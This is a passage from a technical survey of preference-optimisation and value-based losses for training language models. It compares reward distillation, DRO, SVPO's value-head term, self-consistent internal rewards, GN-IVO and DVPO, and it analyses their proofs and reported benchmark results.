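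Even with the right sign, $u$ doesn't settle at the value difference. When $u$ equals the margin, the logistic loss still has a gradient of magnitude 0.5 with respect to $u$, which pushes $u$ higher, and this gradient never quite reaches zero. This happens because the loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to the immediate reward $r$. Two unfinished steps both have $r = 0$, so under the optimal policy the model predicts a 50% chance of winning for each, but the same step always wins in the data. The margin changes the size of each pair's gradient, but it doesn't give $u$ a finite target as a squared error does.

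Yi and colleagues tested whether a margin that varies with the value difference is better than a constant margin or none:

| Model | Test | No margin | Constant margin | Varying margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | MATH500 | 69.6% | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GSM8K | 89.4% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | MATH500 | 48.8% | 49.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | GSM8K | 83.2% | 83.5% | 84.8% |

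The order is the same in all four rows, but the gaps are small. MATH500 has only 500 problems, so the 2.0-point lead over the constant margin on Llama is ten problems, well under one standard error.

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar margin to train a small model using a larger teacher already trained with DPO. They treat the teacher's logits, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities, as estimates of future reward. They combine these into a value for each partial answer, and each token's bonus is the change in that value. Over a whole answer, the bonuses add up to the value at the end minus the value at the prompt. The prompt's value cancels within a pair, so the margin depends only on the teacher's values for the two finished answers.

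Kwon and colleagues argue that these bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, citing a classic result on reward shaping. That result requires the bonuses to add up to the same total for every complete answer to a prompt. The totals are equal here only if the teacher gives all finished answers the same value, and then the margin is always zero. So if the margin has any effect, it also changes which policy is best.

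It's also unclear whether the teacher's value measures reward. Adding the same number to every logit changes this value without changing any probability, and the DPO loss depends only on probabilities, so DPO training doesn't determine the value. Kwon and colleagues report consistent improvements for small models of various sizes, so the margin may well carry useful information, but it doesn't necessarily reflect the reward the teacher learned.

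### When the target is wrong

The methods differ most in how they respond to errors in the target.

| Method | Source of the target | Unit | Effect of a wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward distillation | Reward model | Pair of answers | The policy learns the error, and a small $\beta$ enlarges its effect |
| IPO | The constant 1 | Pair of answers | Close calls and clear wins get the same gap |
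| REBEL | Reward model | Pair of new answers | The error adds up over the rounds |
| Value-based calibration | Reward model, rescaled for each prompt | Pair of answers | Noise grows on prompts with similar answers |
| DVO | Tree search | Step | Accuracy falls when the search is rough |
| LaSeR | Program that checks the answer | One token after the answer | Mainly the self-score suffers |
| Teacher-value distillation | Teacher's logits | Pair of answers | The push has the wrong strength but the right direction |
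| SPPD | Model that scores steps | Pair of steps | Both the label and the margin can be wrong |

If a reward model ranks a pair the wrong way round, with a difference of −0.3, reward distillation trains the policy towards $u = -0.3$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this makes the worse answer about 20 times as likely relative to the better one as it was under the reference policy. If the same number is used as a margin in the logistic loss, the gradient on $u$ starts with a magnitude of 0.43 instead of 0.5, and training still favours the better answer because the preference label sets the direction. When the label is wrong and the reward model is right, distillation has the advantage because its target need not depend on the label.

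SPPD lacks this protection because the same model provides both the labels and the margins. Yi and colleagues use a pair only if its two scores differ by more than 0.5, which removes many doubtful cases but not confident mistakes. When they tested the scoring model on about 546,000 solutions, judging each by its lowest-scoring step, it correctly classified 92.5% of the wrong solutions but only 70.5% of the correct ones. They also warn that the scores may become less reliable as the policy changes, because the scoring model stays fixed. Every fixed target has this weakness to some degree, although REBEL and DVO reduce it by collecting new answers between rounds.

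LaSeR suggests that a noisy target can make a model's self-scores less accurate even when it barely affects the model's writing. On general questions outside mathematics, Yang and colleagues had to replace the checking program with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that makes more mistakes. During training, the F1 score for self-judgement reached only 65 to 70. Mixing these weaker self-scores into the reward signal made the model worse at answering questions, so they left the self-scores out. They suspect the noisy checker, but also suggest that the model may have less knowledge of these subjects.

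Fisch and colleagues' answer to unreliable targets is to use several reward models and prepare for the worst one. For each reward model $r_i$, they ask how much the policy improves on the reference policy, and they maximise the smallest of these improvements minus the usual KL penalty. In training, they minimise

$$\min_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

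so the policy follows whichever reward model it already matches best, while the second term discourages it from abandoning answers that the reference policy often writes. It may seem odd that planning for the worst case leads to the easiest match. Their reasoning is that the least promising reward model is the one whose best policy stays closest to the reference policy.

The proof of this step swaps a maximum and a minimum, which isn't generally valid for a finite list of reward models. Suppose the list has two models, and one is the negative of the other. Any change that raises the reward under one model lowers it under the other, so the cautious choice is to keep the reference policy. The theorem would instead select the best policy for one of the two models. The swap is valid if the set also contains every weighted average of its members. In this example, the average of the two models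 gives every answer the same reward, so the theorem would then select the reference policy. With a finite ensemble, the loss is better seen as a plausible heuristic, and much of the caution comes from the KL term.

The ensemble must also contain a model without the bias. In the summary experiment, Fisch and colleagues trained five reward models on subsets of the data in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. When the full training set favoured short summaries, the policy often followed a reward model that favoured long ones, which was closer to the oracle's preferences. They could build this ensemble because they knew that length was the problem. Using checkpoints from a single reward model's training run instead gave no improvement, presumably because all the checkpoints had learned from the same skewed data.

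## Losses in which both scores learn

An older family of losses sends gradients into both a policy and a value function, so training can correct both scores, whereas a fixed target cannot improve while the policy trains on it. Removing the stop-gradient from SVPO's squared term would be risky because, with a large weight, the policy would pull the value head away from the search results. The older losses avoid this problem because their squared term also contains a reward from outside the model.

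### Path Consistency Learning

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked on general control problems, not on language models. Their objective adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, with a coefficient $\tau$ that plays the role of $\beta$. Leaving out discounting, the optimal policy and its soft-optimal value then satisfy, for every state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$,

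$$V^*(s) - V^*(s') = r(s,a) - \tau\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

Replacing the log-probability with a log-ratio gives the relation behind DVO and SPPD. Adding it up along a path cancels the intermediate values, so it also links the two ends of any sequence of actions. Path Consistency Learning (PCL) trains on the squared mismatch over stretches of $d$ actions:

$$\frac12\Big(V(s_d) - V(s_0) + \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\big[r_i - \tau\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\big]\Big)^2$$

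The gradient flows into both the policy and the value function, each with its own learning rate. Nachum and colleagues prove that if the one-step relation holds for every state and action, the policy and the value function must both be optimal.

Ordinary actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic). The critic predicts how well the current policy will do, so its target changes with every policy update. PCL's value function is trained to predict the optimal value, which doesn't depend on the current policy, so it can learn from old data or from another policy's actions.

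### Direct Reward Optimisation

Richemond and colleagues carried this idea over to language models. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) treats a complete answer as one action and needs only a prompt, one answer and a numerical score, such as a user's thumbs-up. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

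According to Theorem 1 of the paper, the optimal policy and the soft-optimal value of the prompt together minimise this loss. This minimum is unique if the data include exactly the answers that the reference policy could generate.

At the optimum the square is zero for every answer, so any other pair of functions that attains the minimum must also make every square zero. The policy in such a pair must have the form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\tau}/e^{V/\tau}$, and since its probabilities sum to one, only one value of $V(x)$ is possible.

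Take a prompt with two possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\tau = 1$. Each choice of $V$ requires certain probabilities for the loss to be zero:

| $V$ | Better answer | Worse answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 82.4% | 30.3% | 112.8% |
| 0.62 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 61.1% | 22.5% | 83.5% |

Only $V = 0.62$ is consistent with a real policy. By contrast, SVPO's term $(u-v)^2$ is zero whenever the two differences are equal, whatever their size.

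DRO also has no counterpart to SVPO's DPO loss, which opposes the squared loss. At DRO's optimum every residual is zero, so the gradient is zero for both functions.

However, if the data contain only the better answer, $V = 1$ with an unchanged policy also gives zero loss, because the value function accounts for the whole reward and there is no error left to train the policy. DRO is meant for data with one answer per prompt, where this can happen for every prompt. The main protection is that $V$ takes only the prompt as input. It can't match each reward without memorising the prompts, so across many similar prompts it has to predict something like an average.

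The value of $\tau$ determines how the two functions share the correction. For a single answer with residual $e$, a step of plain gradient descent changes $V$ in proportion to $e$ and the implicit reward in proportion to $\tau^2 e$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the value function would account for 99% of the correction. Richemond and colleagues multiply the policy's gradient by $1/\tau$, which lowers that share to 91%. They report that this works better and suspect that the loss is otherwise badly conditioned, meaning it is much more sensitive to one set of parameters than to the other. Their main experiments use $\tau = 1$, where the factor has no effect.

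An inaccurate value function also biases the policy in DRO, because the answers come from a fixed dataset and the error doesn't average out. When a policy learns from answers it has just sampled, subtracting a wrong $V(x)$ from every reward adds noise but no bias. For DRO, the paper bounds the resulting error in the policy's log-probabilities by a quantity proportional to the value error divided by $\tau$, so a smaller $\tau$ requires a more accurate value function.

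### Results for DRO

Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models on UltraFeedback and had PaLM 2 compare the answers. The baseline was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also learns from single rated answers but has no value function.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
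| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

The direct comparisons have standard deviations of about one percentage point across five sets of 1,000 prompts, so DRO's lead is clear. KTO was also run with three values of $\tau$ and only its best result was kept, while DRO used its default. But some of the lead may come from DRO having more information. DRO used the scores themselves, while KTO needs good-or-bad labels, which were assigned by checking whether each score was above the average of its batch.

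### What the sharing test suggests for SVPO

Richemond and colleagues also tested whether one network can serve as both policy and value function. They trained the smaller model for 10,000 steps instead of 40,000 and varied whether the value function gave one number per batch or several.

| Networks | Value outputs | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Several | 76.6% |
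| Separate | One per batch | 72.1% |
| Shared | One per batch | 57.6% |
| Shared | Several | 55.5% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so sharing removed most of the benefit. This seems to count against SVPO, whose value head shares the policy's trunk.

However, the shared version of DRO uses the policy's logits as its value outputs, so any correction to the value directly changes the numbers that determine the next token. SVPO's value head has its own weights, so the two scores can interfere only through the trunk. A pretrained model's logits also start at levels unrelated to rewards, and forcing them to predict rewards may make the model write worse. Chen and colleagues avoid an abrupt start by first training the value head together with the supervised loss.

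The tasks also differ, since DRO's value function has to learn the soft-optimal value of a prompt from scattered ratings of chat answers, while SVPO's value head learns from search results on mathematics problems.

There is also a precedent for complete sharing. In Unified PCL, Nachum and colleagues use one network that estimates the value of each action, $Q(s,a)$, and compute both other quantities from it:

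$$V(s) = \tau\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\tau}$$

Adding a constant to every $Q(s,a)$ raises the value and leaves the policy unchanged, so the same outputs can represent both. Using different learning rates for the gradients through the policy and through the value still helped.

The DRO result is therefore a reason to test SVPO with a separate value network, but it doesn't measure how much the shared trunk hurts SVPO. Such a test would take little compute at this scale and would show whether sharing the trunk to save memory lowers accuracy.

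### SVPO's term in legal reasoning

At least one later method copies SVPO's regularisation term. In *Towards Stepwise Domain Knowledge-Driven Reasoning Optimization and Reflection Improvement*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train models on legal questions with four possible answers, letting them look up relevant articles of law between reasoning steps. The loss combines DPO, a squared error for the value head, a supervised loss and the term $(u - \mathrm{sg}[v])^2$, which they credit to Chen and colleagues.

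They no longer train the head with SVPO's margin loss, which pushes every value difference up to 0.5. Instead, they use only pairs whose search values differ by at least a set amount, because a smaller difference may just mean that the search was too short. For the same reason, the squared error ignores small deviations from the search value. With a tolerance of 0.04 on the squared error, for example, the head could be wrong by up to 0.2 without any correction. The regularisation term therefore gets a target closer to the search values.

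But the search values now depend partly on the head's own predictions. SVPO's search records 0 for an unfinished solution, whereas Liu and colleagues record the head's prediction. Suppose a step has led to one correct answer, one wrong answer and two unfinished solutions that the head scores at 0.6. SVPO would give the step a value of 0, but Liu and colleagues' method gives it $(1 - 1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.3$. If the head's predictions are too high, part of that error enters its own training targets. Finished answers limit the error because they bring in outside information, but they limit it less when most branches are unfinished.

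### Two judges inside one model

The anchor is weakest when all labels come from the model. In self-rewarding training, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, judges them, and then trains on its own preferences with DPO. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* that such a model can judge answers in two ways, through its implicit reward and through its reply when asked which answer is better.

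In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the two judges disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as two coin tosses would differ. This held even for pairs the model had just trained on.

Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards, adds a loss that pulls the judges together. Let $p$ be the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the first answer being better, and $q$ the probability from the prompted judge. When the implicit reward is confident, giving either answer more than 70%, the loss for the prompted judge is

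$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[p]\big) + H(q)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is largest at 50%. A mirror-image term trains the implicit reward whenever the prompted judge is confident. The stop-gradients make each judge a fixed target for the other, and the confidence threshold decides which of them has to move.

The entropy term is there to stop both judges from settling on 50%, where they would agree about nothing. It does more than that. Writing out the two parts, the entropy cancels half of the KL divergence and leaves

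$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is linear in $q$, so its minimum is at an endpoint. If $p = 0.75$, the loss pushes $q$ towards 1 rather than towards 0.75. Once $q$ passes 0.7, the mirror-image term starts to push $p$ towards 1 as well, so the loss, taken literally, trains both judges towards certainty.

When both judges are confident but disagree, the loss moves each towards the other's choice. Suppose $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.2$. If both learn at the same rate, the log-odds of $q$ rise about three times as fast as those of $p$ fall. When $q$ reaches 0.3, the prompted judge is no longer confident enough to serve as a target, and from then on only $q$ moves, so both judges end up favouring the choice of the more confident one, whether or not it is right.

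Zhou and colleagues exclude pairs on which the two judges still disagree from the DPO loss. The model updates the labels at every training step. To reduce bias, they average the prompted judge's scores over two wordings and both orders of the answers, and they subtract a length penalty.

After three rounds with 4,000 prompts each, the model was tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, here with a correction for length.

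| Source of the labels | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge alone | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward alone | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| Separate reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| Both judges, with the consistency loss | 10.8% | 24.9% |

The full method clearly works better than using either judge alone, but the consistency loss may not be the main reason. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round without it, the model scored 22.7% on AlpacaEval instead of 24.9%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so this difference is only about one standard error. The model started that round at 18.5%, so most of the round's improvement came without the loss. But the model had already trained with the loss for two rounds, so the loss's full effect could be larger.

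The two scores share a network and can make the same error. Both tend to be higher for longer answers, so Zhou and colleagues introduced the length penalty. The average answer still grew from 953 to 1,941 on AlpacaEval's length measure.

Training for agreement also makes agreement less informative. If two independent judges are each right 70% of the time, they are right in 84% of the cases where they agree. If training makes them identical, they always agree and are right 70% of the time. The consistency loss cannot detect mistakes that the judges share, so an external test is essential. Zhou and colleagues used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with reliable labels. With the stronger of their two starting models, accuracy on pairs where the judges agreed rose from round to round. This suggests that the judges were not simply copying each other's mistakes, at least on questions of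 that kind.

### Replacing the value function with other answers

Several groups have instead removed the learned value function from DRO-style losses. The simplest way is to collect more than one answer per prompt. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, who include two of DRO's authors, start from the fact that the optimal policy gives every answer to a prompt the same value of

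$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

They minimise the variance of this quantity over the answers to each prompt, in practice by comparing each answer with the average of the others. They prove that the optimal policy is again the only minimum, under a condition on the data like DRO's. They say that the value function is needed only when each prompt has a single answer. With two answers, the update is the same as in Fisch and colleagues' reward distillation, up to a constant factor, so removing the value function from DRO brings back a fixed target.

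Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, object that DRO's joint training is unstable, because errors in the value function mislead the policy and the policy's changes then affect the value function. They keep the squared loss but compute the value from all the dataset's answers to the prompt:

$$\hat V(x) = \tau\log\sum_j \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y_j)/\tau}$$

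This formula would be right if the sum covered every possible answer. For a handful of sampled answers, the usual estimate is a plain average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over samples from the reference policy, which gives a very different result. Suppose a prompt has two sampled answers with rewards of 1 and −1, each with a log-probability of −100 under the reference policy, and $\tau = 1$.

| Estimate of the value | Target log-ratio, good answer | Target log-ratio, bad answer |
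|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.57 | −1.43 |
| Printed formula | +99.9 | +97.9 |

The loss as printed would push up the probabilities of both answers almost equally hard, much like supervised fine-tuning on good and bad answers alike. But Faye and colleagues report that their models stayed close to the reference policy, which is hard to reconcile with the formula's targets, so their code may compute something else. This is worth checking before using the method.

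On UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4o preferred reward partitioning to DRO in 85% to 90% of comparisons across six models. On other benchmarks, reward partitioning's win rate against DRO was only about 50% to 60%. DRO also seems to have been a weak baseline. Reward partitioning beat the models trained only with supervised fine-tuning 81% to 89% of the time, close to its UltraFeedback win rate against DRO, which suggests DRO had barely improved on them. In Richemond and colleagues' experiments, DRO beat its starting model about 80% of the time. Faye and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method and model. DRO drifted far from the reference policy on the Llama and Qwen models, so a lower learning rate might have helped it.

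Their ablation is more informative about the value estimate, which seems to help a little. Without $\hat V$, the win rate against the supervised models fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. The method doesn't need many answers per prompt. Keeping only a quarter of them lowered the win rate by 3 to 4 points, but keeping three quarters gave slightly higher win rates than keeping all.

### Soft-optimal values without a value head

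Neither of these methods scores partial answers. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, do this with the policy's own log-ratios. Their method, GN-IVO, samples a group of complete answers to a prompt and cuts them all off at the same randomly chosen point. It then trains on

$$-\sum_i w_i\,\log\frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\tau}}$$

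Here $R_i$ is the final reward of answer $i$, and $\rho_i$ is the probability of its prefix under the current policy divided by the prefix's probability under the policy that generated it. Dividing by the group's total cancels the unknown constant $Z(x)$, so the method needs no value network.

Choi and colleagues prove that a closely related loss recovers the soft-optimal values up to a constant for each prompt and length. A policy's log-ratios should match these values, whereas SVPO's head predicts a Monte Carlo value. The theorem uses the unnormalized weights $e^{R_i/\tau}$, but they divide the weights by their sum for stability, and this division matters in small groups.

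Suppose one prefix leads to a correct answer half the time and another never does, with rewards of ±1 and $\tau = 0.1$. Under the soft-optimal values, the odds of the better prefix should rise by a factor of about 240 million. In groups of two with the practical weights, the better prefix has a weight of nearly 1 when its answer is correct and 0.5 when both answers are wrong. Its average weight is 0.75, so the loss is smallest when its odds rise by a factor of 3. The smaller shift is less of a problem because the method samples new answers from the improved policy and repeats the update, so the shifts build up. Larger groups also come closer to the theorem, and Choi and colleagues found that results improved with group size.

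They compared GN-IVO with DRO and with OREO, which extends DRO to partial answers by training a value network for every step. GRPO served as another baseline without a value network. The table gives average rewards for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

| Method | Value network | Helpful answers | Summaries | Prompts for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | For the whole answer | 1.32 | 3.10 | 0.350 |
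| OREO | For every token | 0.88 | 2.72 | 0.291 |
| GRPO | None | 2.01 | 2.34 | 0.358 |
| GN-IVO, complete answers only | None | 2.56 | 3.40 | 0.371 |
| GN-IVO | None | 3.37 | 3.35 | 0.384 |

DRO and OREO train on one answer per prompt, while the other methods use a group, so part of the gap may come from the extra samples. Comparing DRO with OREO is fairer, and OREO did worse on all three tasks. Choi and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate value estimates at individual tokens, which then lead to bad policy updates. Switching GN-IVO from complete to partial answers improved its results or left them about level, so partial answers are probably not the problem.

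GN-IVO's advantage is less certain in mathematics. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it solved 30.0% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 26.6% for GRPO, 23.3% for DRO and 16.6% for OREO. The competition has only 30 problems, so GN-IVO solved one more than GRPO.

SVPO's head may be less vulnerable than OREO's network because it learns directly from search values. GN-IVO's policy also lacks a separate value head to guide beam search, where SVPO's head had its clearest benefit.

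### A value model that stops learning

Another option is to keep the value model but stop training it jointly with the policy. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* that joint training is wasteful when all the feedback comes from a fixed dataset, because the value model receives no new information while its target keeps moving as the policy changes. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), first trains a value model on partial answers, then freezes it and uses it to train the policy with PPO's update rule. The value model also reads some of the policy's answers to other prompts, to help it predict how that policy will continue.

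The frozen model judged held-out answers better than a critic trained with PPO:

| Test data | Base model | Frozen value model | PPO's critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3, 8 billion | 68.1% | 60.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Mistral, 7 billion | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 3, 8 billion | 63.3% | 57.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Mistral, 7 billion | 60.8% | 53.8% |

This test suits the frozen model because it learned from answers by many models. PPO's critic learns to predict the results of one policy and, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, works best on answers that policy is likely to write.

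The effect on the trained policies therefore matters more. Starting from Llama 3 Instruct, DVPO scored 39.2% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, compared with 36.3% for PPO, 34.1% for GRPO and 32.6% for DPO. Starting from the Llama 3 base model after supervised fine-tuning on a smaller dataset, DVPO scored 11.8% and PPO 11.7%. Freezing the critic did not lower scores in these tests, and Huang and colleagues report that it reduced memory use by 30–40% and training time by 30–45%. They warn that the frozen model can't adapt if the policy moves far from the data or if new feedback arrives.

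SVPO could easily use the same idea, because its value head is already pre-trained when the preference stage begins. One pass over the pairs would give a value difference for each, and the regularisation term could use these stored differences as its targets. Updates to the shared trunk would then not change the targets, and the term would need no stop-gradient. The value head could keep learning for use in beam search. The stored values would describe the policy before preference training, but so do the search values that SVPO already uses.
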